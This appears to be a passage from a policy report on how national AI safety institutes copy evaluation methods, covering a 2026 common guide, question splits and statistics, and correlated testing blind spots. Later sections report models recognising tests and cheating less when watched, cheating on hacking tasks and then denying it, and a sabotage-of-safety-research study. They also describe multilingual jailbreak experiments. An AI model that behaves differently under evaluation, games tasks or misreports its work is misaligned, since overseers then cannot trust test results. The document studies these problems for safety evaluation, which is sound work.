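Kenya's four evaluators learned their work by taking part in joint tests. In July 2026 the Network published a 20-page guide to automated evaluations, its first document on best practice, for people who have not had that chance. Copying is easier to trace in the guide than in the mandates, because the guide has references and its two main forerunners are also public.

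### From an American draft to a common guide

CAISI, the American centre inside NIST, published the first forerunner on 30 January 2026, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations numbered AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI drew on its work with American AI developers and on NIST's measurement research. It invited comments until the end of March.

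Two weeks after the draft came out, the Network published eight points of agreement and five open questions from its San Diego meeting of December 2025. NIST wrote that this consensus "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", including the draft. CAISI had hosted the meeting, so it had a good opportunity to shape the list. But NIST had an interest in claiming credit, and the meeting took place before the draft came out, so CAISI could also have put other members' ideas into the draft. The points are too general to show who influenced whom. Ten institutes could easily have agreed, without any American text, that evaluators should know what they are testing for and check their results.

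UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* announced that Britain, as the Network's coordinator, would lead work to turn the list into detailed guidance. The July guide kept some of the February list's wording but left out some of its points. Its advice on objectives opens with four sentences from the list, and the only change is that an evaluation now needs "a well-defined reason" instead of "a reason".

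| Agreed in San Diego | In the July guide |
|---|---|
| Set clear objectives | Yes, partly in the same words |
| Make methods transparent and repeatable | Yes, mainly as advice on records and logs |
| Fit elicitation to the purpose of the test | Yes, in the most detail |
| Check the quality of the results | Yes, as advice on debugging |
| Report each evaluation separately | No |
| Make headline findings easy to understand | No |
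| Strengthen validity and state uncertainty | Yes |
| Consider different languages and cultures | No |

The guide borrows from NIST just as openly. The members write that they built on existing guidance, "most notably" AI 800-2, and the guide's two main parts have nearly the same titles as the first two parts of the NIST draft. The guide has no equivalent of the draft's third part, on analysis and reporting, which probably explains why it leaves out two of the San Diego points.

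It is harder to explain why the members left out languages. They had devoted much of two joint exercises to the subject and had seen safeguards that held in one language fail in another. The guide's 27 references include none of the reports on the three joint exercises. The guide does include some lessons from those exercises, such as reading transcripts and checking judge models against people. But a newcomer could follow every instruction and still test a model only in English.

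### Whose methods the guide passes on

In the text and footnotes, the members cite AI 800-2 ten times and another NIST paper once. They cite the British institute's own publications five times, a joint British and American paper twice, and the Starter Kit, a Singaporean manual, three times. They cite the EU's code of practice and a scientific paper that the AI Office helped to write once each. They cite nothing published by the institutes of Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya or South Korea.

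The count overstates the American share. Seven of the ten references to AI 800-2 only send the reader there for more detail. The British references are fewer, but most concern elicitation, where the guide's instructions are most specific. NIST's draft calls this process "performance optimisation", but the members preferred "capability elicitation", the term the British institute was already using. Singapore's contribution includes an example about hiring software, in which an employer who fears missing a good candidate should measure something different from one who wants to filter out weak ones. Singapore's institute used the same example in its own paper that month.

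The bibliography also shows how small this professional circle is. C. Ududec co-wrote seven of the 27 works listed, including the joint British and American paper, and JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, co-wrote three. This is close to what DiMaggio and Powell meant by normative isomorphism. The same specialists write academic papers, build the software and advise governments, so many of these methods would probably have reached the institutes even without the Network.

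Relying so heavily on AI 800-2 has a practical drawback, because it was only a draft. In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a coalition of American civil rights and civil society groups welcomed the draft but said it hoped NIST would strengthen and expand it. NIST does not seem to have published a final version. If it publishes one with large changes, the guide's links will still lead readers to the January 2026 draft.

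### From a question to a score

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote the guide for third-party evaluators, organisations that test other people's models. A small firm testing a model's knowledge of chemistry, for example, should first write down the purpose of the test, because a drug company choosing an assistant and a ministry worried about poisons need different tests.

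The firm then defines its construct, the ability it wants to measure, such as answering graduate-level chemistry questions. It also states what it is leaving out. If the questions require long calculations, it should measure chemistry and arithmetic separately where it can, because otherwise a low score won't show which one the model is bad at.

Next the firm looks through existing benchmarks, many of which come ready to run in Inspect or Moonshot. The members advise reading some of the questions instead of trusting the title. They also advise checking the difficulty, since a benchmark on which every leading model scores 97% can no longer distinguish them. A score from human experts helps because 10% could be a strong result on a very hard test. If the questions have been public for years, the model may have been trained on the answers.

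Before running anything, the firm decides how to make its comparisons fair. The rubric and the grader should be the same for every model, but the prompts can differ. To measure each model at its best, the firm may give each one the prompt that suits it.

The next step is elicitation, in which the firm tries different prompts and levels of reasoning effort and records each version and why it was dropped. Some variation is beyond the firm's control. A model can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero, the least random setting, because of how the provider batches requests. Two providers may also offer the same model with different abilities, for instance because one has compressed it to save money. The firm therefore records the provider, and also whether the model's safeguards were on.

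It then tries a few questions before paying for the full test. During the full run, it keeps complete logs of the model answering and the judge model grading. It asks each question several times if it can afford to, and has people regrade a sample of the answers.

The last step is debugging, which the members want evaluators to do throughout the run. The firm reads transcripts, especially of failures, to find misunderstood instructions, unintended refusals and cheating, such as searching for the answers online. Transcripts may show that the model recognised that it was being tested, but the members concede that a model can notice this without mentioning it.

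One check in the guide seems too weak. To find out whether a provider is serving a damaged copy of a model, the firm should compare its results on an "exploratory set" with the developer's published score, but the members suggest using only two to five questions. If the developer reports 80% and the damaged copy's true score is 60%, the copy will still get at least four out of five questions right about a third of the time. The check would catch a model that barely works, but would often miss one that is moderately worse.

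### Keeping some questions for the end

The guide's most exact rule is about how to divide the questions. An exploratory set is for getting to know the model. A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, is for trying out prompts and settings. The remaining 20–30% form the evaluation set, which the firm doesn't look at until it has finished tuning. Only this set counts towards the published score. The members refer readers to the British institute for more detail on the method.

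With 100 chemistry questions, the firm might use 3 for exploring, 72 for tuning and 25 for the final score. If the model gets about half of the 25 right, the uncertainty is large. For a success rate *p* on *n* questions,

*95% margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)*

With *p* at 0.5 and *n* at 25, the margin is about 20 percentage points either way. If the firm had used all 100 questions for the score instead of splitting them, the margin would have been half that, about 10 points. If one model scores 50% and another 70% on 25 questions each, the gap could be due to chance.

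The split is still worth making, because tuning on the same questions used for scoring inflates the score in a way the margin does not show. Suppose the firm tries 20 prompts on all 100 questions, and every prompt has a true success rate of 50%. If luck affects each prompt separately, the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average. The firm would then publish 59% as the result of careful elicitation, though it had only picked the luckiest prompt. In practice this inflation is smaller because the prompts share the same questions, but someone who rewrites a prompt after reading the questions the model got wrong can easily include a hint, which raises the score further.

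If the firm instead uses the 72 tuning questions to choose its prompt and tests it on 25 new ones, it can expect a score of about 50% again. That score is imprecise, but readers can see by how much. The members call using the same questions for both steps one of the "most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation.

Better statistics can recover some of the lost precision, though they can't make 25 questions as informative as 100. In a companion report, AI 800-3, NIST tried a family of statistical models on results from 22 frontier models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases these methods measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

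The members add in a footnote that the percentages are a rule of thumb, and that the absolute number of questions in the exploratory or tuning set is usually what matters. With 10,000 questions, the firm could tune on 500 and keep the rest for the score, which would bring the final margin down to about one point. But on a set of 40 tasks, the size of the hacking benchmark Cybench, the rule would leave only 8 to 12 for the score, and with 10 tasks the margin is about 31 points.

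The proportions look odd. They resemble a common split in machine learning, where most data goes to training because a model with millions of adjustable numbers needs a lot of it. Choosing between 20 prompts needs much less. With 100 questions, the firm could tune on 30 and keep 67 for the score, which would give a margin of error of about 12 points. But with so few tuning questions, it would be more likely to pick a mediocre prompt and understate what the model can do. Understating the model's ability is a serious mistake when testing whether it can help a poisoner, but a minor one when a school wants a homework assistant.

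### What the guide leaves out

Of the five main kinds of test that institutes use, the guide covers only automated question sets. It leaves out agentic evaluations, red-teaming, studies of behavioural tendencies and human uplift studies. It also doesn't cover how to write new tests, how to interpret results, or assessments in which an expert judges whether a model works at a professional level. For agentic tests, the members point to a METR protocol, two academic papers and AI 800-2, and note that many of the guide's practices also apply. For uplift studies, they point to a report by RAND, an American research organisation. They recommend no reading on red-teaming, expert assessment or behavioural tendencies.

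The guide therefore covers almost none of the tests for which the British and American institutes are best known, such as simulated attacks on company networks and attempts to break a model's safeguards.

The members chose tests that are graded automatically, but they warn that automating the grading can create "selection pressure towards constructs that are readily machine-scoreable". A program can easily check whether a model named the right reagent. It is much harder to check whether the model's advice would help a beginner rescue a failed reaction, which a ministry would care about more. A firm in a hurry may test only whether the model can name reagents and report the result as chemistry ability.

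Their remedy is to decide deliberately whether automation suits the purpose, then to compare the machine's grades with people's on a sample. That is sensible, but the comparison can only show how well the firm graded the questions it asked, and can't reveal any it left out.

The members reasonably began with automated tests, because newcomers are likely to run these first. NIST considers them particularly useful for organisations short of time, expertise or resources. A firm that can't properly test a model with a set of questions would surely do worse at testing an agent with internet access.

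But a newcomer with a small budget may never get to the second kind of test, especially if the first satisfies clients. Those clients are unlikely to read the list of exclusions, and they may be impressed that a firm followed the "best practice" of ten governments' institutes. The members recommend a "layered" approach that combines several methods, but they explain only one. There therefore seems to be a greater danger that people will mistake this guide for the whole of good practice than the danger the members warn about, whether or not any institute has yet missed a risk because of it.

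### Four papers on the open questions

The February 2026 list ended with five questions on which the members had not agreed: whether a test should start from a theory of how the model could cause harm, what evaluators should do first when money is short, what they should publish, how strict report templates should be, and how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it. Members have since written papers on four of these questions.

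Singapore AISI took up the last question in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), which points out that a model's tendency to invent facts causes different errors in different products. A customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy, and an agent with access to payments might send the wrong refund. Evaluators can learn little about either error from a good score on a public benchmark.

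The paper recommends testing the product the way its users reach it, with the same tools and filters, and on questions that resemble real use. Software that writes medical notes, for example, should be tested on summarizing actual kinds of consultation, not on multiple-choice questions. Some failures should be unacceptable whatever the average score, and the evaluator should retest until the developer has fixed them. Singapore AISI also advises against using judge models by default, because they can share the biases of the system they are grading.

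Tailoring tests to a specific setting conflicts with the Network's other aims. AISI presented the common guide as a way to make evaluations more comparable, but the more closely a test fits one hospital's software, the less its result applies to anyone else's. Singapore lists this among the problems it has not solved.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* calls for evaluators to be open about their methods, declare their ties to the developer, and give a confidence interval with almost every score. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 is not clearly better. If both models answered the same 100 questions, comparing their answers question by question can sometimes show a difference that overlapping intervals hide.

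Canada also wants evaluators to withhold a large share of their test questions from the public, so that developers cannot train a model on them or use them to generate similar ones. The July guide's split has a different purpose, which is to keep questions from the evaluator who is tuning the prompts. NIST has begun to do something similar to what Canada recommends. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that tests models on hidden data, at first only models that handle images as well as text.

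The French institute, INESIA, addressed how to test models with scarce resources. According to AISI, it recommends starting with the decision a test is meant to inform and asking which results would change that decision. It also recommends running light tests first and going further only if they find something. The EU had approached the same problem from a regulator's perspective. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes the question as how evaluations can give meaningful information about risks "without imposing excessive burden". In the July guide, the members still left open which of their recommendations an evaluator with few resources should put first.

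The fourth paper came from the AI Office's safety unit and, judging by Canada's description, concerns the risks or opportunities that a test is meant to examine. Nobody has written a paper on report templates. The Canadian AI Safety Institute expects evaluators to use more templates and wants them to stay flexible. The discussion in San Diego had ended with roughly the same view.

### Revisions and use since July

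As of early December 2026, the members do not seem to have published their planned guidance on agents or revised the first guide. Singapore and South Korea have run a joint test of agentic systems, so some members have recent experience to draw on.

Others have written about testing agents in the meantime. Ghosh (2026) published *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* on the website of the AI company Hugging Face that November. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) cites audits that found frequent flaws in widely used agent benchmarks: incomplete answer checkers, test environments that a model can exploit, and missing statistical tests. Steunebrink wants experts in the field to write or specify the tasks, and wants results to show where a system fails, not only an average. The Network's advice on logs and uncertainty would help with some of these flaws, but its guide does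 not cover building tests, and evaluators also need to know how to build a reliable checker.

In August, NIST published another draft, AI 200-2, a broader framework for assessing the real-world effects of AI systems, including agents. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method by which organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". This approach is close to Singapore's position and quite different from a common set of benchmarks. The comment period ended on 6 October.

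The clearest evidence that anyone is using the July guide comes from inside the Network. Canada's paper cites it together with AI 800-2 and describes its own proposals as consistent with both. No evaluator outside the Network seems to have published a test that it says followed the guide. However, the guide is less than five months old, and a firm could follow its advice without mentioning it. Much of that advice is too common to show where a firm learned it, but an exploratory set of two to five questions, followed by the 70–80% and 20–30% split, would be a fairly good sign that the firm had used the guide.

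## Whether copied methods miss the same risks

The seven cases differ a good deal in what the institutes copied and in how far it changed their tests.

| Case | What they copied | Route | What they changed | Effect on testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandates | The name and perhaps the focus on advanced models | Imitation after the 2023 summit | Each host agency kept its own kind of work | Small |
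| China's counterpart | The title and a general idea of the job | Academics and diplomats | A coalition without staff replaced the institute | None directly, as members test on their own |
| Access agreements | Probably the practice of testing before release | British and American contact | American purpose moved to national security | Large in two countries, slight elsewhere |
| Testing software | Inspect's code and default settings | Free download, professional contacts | Settings, sandboxes and network rules | Quicker tests that others can repeat |
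| Joint tests | Public benchmarks | The Network | Languages, some local names, ten new tasks | Exposed errors in scoring and set-up |
| Kenya's role | Singapore's tasks and grading rules | Taking part | Kenya added its own fraud tasks | Better grading in Kiswahili, no documented runs of its own |
| Written guidance | An American draft and British advice on elicitation | Drafting within the Network | Members left out reporting and languages | Little visible use so far |

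Copying a title or a mandate barely affected which risks the institutes test for. If several institutes miss the same risks for the same reason, the cause is more likely to be the software defaults, public benchmarks and written advice they used.

### A model of shared misses

Suppose that each of *n* institutes misses a certain risk with probability *p*, and that a share *b* of those misses has a common cause, such as a benchmark that leaves the risk out. The probability that all of them miss it is then about

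*bp + (1 − bp) × ((1 − b)p)^n*

Here *bp* is the chance that the common cause makes every institute miss the risk. The rest of the formula is the chance that it does not, but each institute misses the risk for its own reasons. Reliability engineers use similar models to work out how far they can trust backup equipment.

If each institute has a 20% chance of missing a risk (*p* = 0.2) and half of those misses are common to all institutes (*b* = 0.5), three institutes all miss the risk about 10% of the time. If their misses were independent, that would happen 0.8% of the time (0.2³). Adding more institutes hardly helps, because the chance that they all miss the risk can't fall below *bp*, which is 10%.

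An institute usually copies a test because the test is better than one it could write alone, which weakens the case against copying. Suppose instead that tests institutes write themselves each miss the risk with probability 0.4, and that these misses have no common cause.

| Number of institutes | All miss it with copied tests | All miss it with home-made tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 16% |
| 3 | 10% | 6.4% |
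| 10 | 10% | 0.01% |

In this example, copying makes it less likely that every institute misses the risk when there are two institutes, but more likely when there are three. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured *p* or *b* for any institute, and different values can reverse the result. With three institutes, copying would be safer if the common cause explained a tenth of the misses in copied tests instead of half, because all three would then miss the risk only 2.6% of the time. It would also be safer if a quarter of the misses in home-made tests had a common cause of their own, because three institutes using those tests would then all miss the risk about 12% of the time.

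The model assumes that all the institutes are equally good and that a warning from one of them is enough. In practice, an institute that alone found a danger would have to convince the others. The least realistic assumption is that tests fail independently when each institute writes its own. The institutes hire from one small profession, so they may well make the same mistakes even without copying each other's code.

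Two papers apply this reasoning to AI systems, though not to institutes. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) recommends research on safety techniques that are unlikely to fail in the same situations as the leading ones. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that AI agents built on one model can fail on the same input, and that their agreement then looks like reliability. Similarly, a minister who hears from three institutes that a model is safe could mistake their agreement for reliability, even if their tests all missed the same risk.

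A shared weakness can also get worse while the test stays the same. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) found that all 15 of the automated evaluators it examined, which grade AI agents, tended to accept more failed attempts as the agents became more competent. One judge model accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failures, depending on the agent. Institutes that use the same judge model therefore share a weakness that probably gets worse with each new generation of agents.

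### Harms outside English-language benchmarks

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that a benchmark measures only how thoroughly an attacker searches a list of harms written in advance. Automated red-teaming searches such a list faster and more cheaply than people can, but it cannot find harms missing from it. Most of the people who write these lists work in English and have Western laws and institutions in mind.

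Gaikwad compares this with pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people, and a 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. The calibration was sound for the people it covered, so another laboratory repeating it on similar volunteers would only have confirmed it. Similarly, cryptographers had spent two decades checking the mathematics when the security researcher Ross Anderson looked into cash machine fraud in 1993. He found that thieves had mostly exploited faulty installation and careless staff.

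Gaikwad looked for such a gap in AI by giving Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The model received each request in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and another model labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The experiment took about two hours on a laptop. Gaikwad then dropped the 25 requests about copyright, because the model could not write fluent song lyrics in Yoruba whether or not its safeguards worked.

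In English, the model gave no unsafe answers to the remaining 75 requests. In each of the other languages it gave between five and eight, for a total of 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests, or 9.3%. If the true rates were equal, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about 0.13% of the time.

That last figure probably overstates the certainty, because the 375 requests are the same 75 in five translations, so one poorly guarded request could count five times. The highest rates, 24% in Swahili and in Yoruba, each come from six answers to 25 requests that depend on context. No Yoruba speaker checked the labels. Gaikwad acknowledges most of these weaknesses and calls the experiment an "existence proof".

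A bigger problem is that the experiment translated an English list. It supports the view that safeguards are weaker in other languages, but it can't show Gaikwad's main point, that harms are missing from the list. People who know other places would have to write the tests to show that. Gaikwad cites one such benchmark, UbuntuGuard, which researchers built from questions by 155 African experts. They found that English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages. Gaikwad also cites a finding of up to 195% more safety failures outside English, but that study compared long conversations in other languages with single questions in English, so length may explain part of the difference.

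Developers might close the gap without new testers by fixing the problems that users report after release. Gaikwad concedes that this has some effect. In 2023, researchers using other languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with 9.3% in the new experiment, though the models and methods differ. But databases of AI incidents draw mostly on news in English, so they may never include a fraud that harms people in rural Kenya, even if developers quickly fix the problems that are included.

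Companies and academics wrote most of the benchmarks, so copying between institutes did not create this gap, and the Network's joint tests helped expose it by trying other languages. But an institute that reuses those benchmarks inherits the gap, and the Network's 2026 guide leaves languages out. Copying does seem to perpetuate the gap in this case, since evaluators know how to make a first check and can do it in an afternoon.

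### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, every institute that tests it may be misled at once. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Two of the researchers work at the British institute, and their method can be used with any test that runs in Inspect. They collected 746 records, of which 413 came from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. They showed each record to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the exchange probably came from a benchmark. The record's score was

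*P(eval) = answers of "test" ÷ questions asked*

For each model, they then calculated the probability that a random test record would score higher than a random real one. Random guessing would give 0.5. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted. They also found that every model they asked judged records from Claude models to be more like real use. Two studies that collect their real conversations from different models may therefore rank the same models differently.

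In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) examined whether models recognise tests because they are familiar with the benchmark. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify records from six groups of tests, including two private sets that OpenAI had written for itself. It labelled 98.9–100% of the records in every group, public or private, as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Judging by its written reasoning, the model seemed to recognise the tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

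This is strong evidence that copied tests are not the main cause. An institute that wrote every question itself would still have the problem if it wrote them as exam questions. Copying may have contributed in a looser sense, because testers everywhere learned the same habits, but a rule against sharing benchmarks would not undo that. The problem is also not limited to one country. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models do.

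An institute that only searched transcripts for remarks about testing could also wrongly conclude that models were becoming less aware of being tested. When the British institute tested Claude Opus 4.6, the model mentioned being in a test in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But it was better than Opus 4.5 at recognising tests when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a rise from 12.5% to 45.5%, while IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports a rise from 72% to 80%. These figures may differ because of how the testers asked.

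The evidence on how recognition changes behaviour is thinner. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports a quick experiment with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and telling a model about a test is not quite the same as letting it find out. But an institute that had tested Fable 5.2 with an obvious benchmark could have greatly underestimated how often it cheats.

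Anthropic's own tests also suggest this. In its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts contained internal signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and had let this shape an important choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse.

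In their report on the July 2025 joint test, Seah and colleagues describe an agent that applied for a social security number under an invented identity and then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". They counted at least seven English cases in which an agent seemed to recognise the simulation. If an agent does harm because nothing appears to be at stake, it will look more dangerous than it is.

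Copying has probably helped more than it has hurt with the problem of models telling tests from real work. The British institute took Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic that uses one model to simulate the users and software another model interacts with, and made its simulations more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, that included its tools and its pattern of requests. When the institute gave models ordinary coding tasks in this setting, even the best model was right only 62% of the time in distinguishing records of the tests from records of real work, compared with 50% for guessing.

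The improvement did not fully carry over to the most important tests. Souly and colleagues tested whether models would sabotage safety research at an AI company. They found no sabotage, but the models could still tell the test scenarios from ordinary work. That may be unavoidable, because a model will rarely meet such a situation outside a test. They also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident it wouldn't be caught.

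Williams and colleagues offer another partial remedy. They take real conversations with an older model, remove the last reply, and have the new model write it instead. GPT-5.2 labelled these records as tests about as rarely as it did real conversations. An institute without access to a company's data can do this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With WildChat, estimates of how often a model misbehaves were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. The method is poor at finding rare disasters. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. If every small institute used WildChat, they would all miss whatever people were not yet asking chatbots to do in 2024.

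Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need to look inside models because tests of behaviour alone are becoming less reliable. Institutes can't copy this approach by downloading software, because they need the developer's permission to look inside a model.

### Risks that no common benchmark covers

Some risks depend on what happens after a company releases a model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) criticizes plans for independent testing for concentrating on frontier models and catastrophes. An employer might use the same model to screen job applicants and to draft emails. Only the screening may need an outside check, but testing the model by itself cannot distinguish the two uses.

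In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should examine the developer as well as the model, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety. They also list addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm among the risks. A set of test questions won't reveal that a company is careless about protecting a model's files, and will reveal little about how a lonely teenager will behave after six months with a chatbot.

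Testers' backgrounds also affect which failures they look for. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) points out that companies' own red teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who look for the failures that people in their position can imagine. The institutes recruit from much the same group, so the criticism probably applies to them too.

Copying explains some of these gaps better than others. It explains little about bias, because the institutes have a method for testing it and have chosen not to use it. Evaluators have tested models for bias for years, but British ministers took it off their institute's list in 2025. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, lists that decision among the reasons for calling the institute's legitimacy "strained". No document shows that other governments followed Britain, though the Network's joint tests have also left bias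 out.

Dependence on chatbots is a harder case, because testers would have to follow people for months. They know roughly how to run such a study, but the results may arrive after the developer has replaced the model. Testers already prefer quick tests because they cost less, and copying the Network's guide, which leaves out such studies, could strengthen that preference.

There is no test to copy for the broadest risks. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests that the most serious failure may be the gradual loss of society's ability to notice and correct mistakes. For example, doctors might stop questioning an AI system's advice and, after some years, have too little practice to recognise a wrong answer. An institute probably could not measure this before a model's release, so every institute would probably miss it even if it had copied nothing from the others.

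### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation offers a case with a known outcome. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Regulators in other countries relied on most of the FAA's work instead of repeating it, as their agreements with the United States encouraged them to. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

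Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities later reviewed the certification and concluded that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. The foreign regulators who accepted the certificate therefore shared that gap in knowledge. In the model above, *b* was close to 1. When *b* is 1, the formula gives *p* for any number of regulators, so ten approvals gave little more assurance than one.

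This reliance ended after the second crash. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after that, both before the United States. The European regulator then did its own review and let the aircraft fly again about two months after the FAA did.

The comparison with AI fails in two ways. Foreign regulators accepted the FAA's result, whereas institutes that share a test usually run it themselves and can notice if something looks wrong. The regulators were more like the institutes that can't test unreleased models and have to take British or American findings on trust. Aviation regulators could also have found the fault with their existing methods, because they routinely ask what happens when one sensor fails. When a model recognizes that it is being tested, a second reviewer would not know what to do differently.

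The 737 MAX is also a case chosen because it went wrong. Regulators have relied on each other's certificates for decades, which freed effort for other checks, and flying became extremely safe over that time. The case shows how reliance can fail, but not that every country should certify every aircraft from scratch. The crashes also revealed the mistake, whereas if several institutes overlook a model's ability to help someone build a weapon, they may not find out for years.

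### The case for common methods

Common tests let people compare results. A government that wants to know whether this year's models are better at hacking than last year's has to give both the same tasks under the same conditions. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) similarly argues that AI companies will learn faster from each other if they share technical standards. These benefits justify having some common tests, but not running only those.

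A common test also makes mistakes easier to find, if institutes do not all run it the same way. If the three institutes in the Network's 2024 pilot had used different benchmarks, they would have had no reason to expect matching scores or to look for the scoring error they found. In July 2025 the French institute noticed that the judge models were instructed to identify the type of task they were grading, which the testers already knew. It wrote a version without that step. South Korea's institute varied the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with five runs at each, and found no significant effect on how the agents handled fraud and sensitive information. Both institutes could judge their changes against the version that Singapore had run for everyone.

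Institutes can also pass on a warning more easily if they use similar tests. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a British study cheated on hacking tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. Anyone using similar tasks now knows to check how a model got its answer. Shared habits can also be dangerous, as the British institute found with open internet access in its cyber tests, an incident covered in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026).

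The strongest argument for copying is that small countries may have no good alternative. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 30 provisions that require a national authority to evaluate AI, and 23 that create institutes, toolkits or programmes without requiring anyone to undergo a test. Many of these bodies will need tests to run, and few will have Britain's budget. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power.

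The model supports this argument up to a point. With three institutes and the same copied tests as before, tests that the institutes write themselves do better only if each misses the risk less than about 47% of the time. An institute with four evaluators could easily do worse than that on a subject such as biological weapons. With ten institutes the limit rises to about 79%, so diversity becomes more valuable as more institutes join, even if some of them are not very good.

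Small institutes can also do independent work where they have an advantage, and this does not always require a frontier institute's budget. Adan and colleagues describe AfroBench, in which African researchers tested models in 64 African languages using computing credits from two companies. The researchers adapted many of the tasks from English, so AfroBench is only partly independent of the usual benchmarks. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours of processor time for a speech recognition study it designed itself.

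Institutes don't have to choose between copying everything and copying nothing. Suppose that three institutes run the copied test, which they all fail together about 10% of the time, and that one of them adds a home-made test that misses the risk with probability 0.4. If the two tests fail independently, the chance that every test misses it is

*0.10 × 0.4 = 0.04*

That 4% is lower than the 6.4% for three home-made tests, and two of the institutes have done no extra work. A second independent test would reduce the 4% to 1.6%.

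How much a new test adds depends on whether it avoids the flaw that makes the existing tests miss the same risks. Kenya's tasks about mobile-payment fraud might avoid it, because the people who wrote them knew about something the public benchmarks had left out. A new set of exam questions would add much less if the flaw is that models recognise exams, as GPT-5.2 did with nearly all of OpenAI's private ones.
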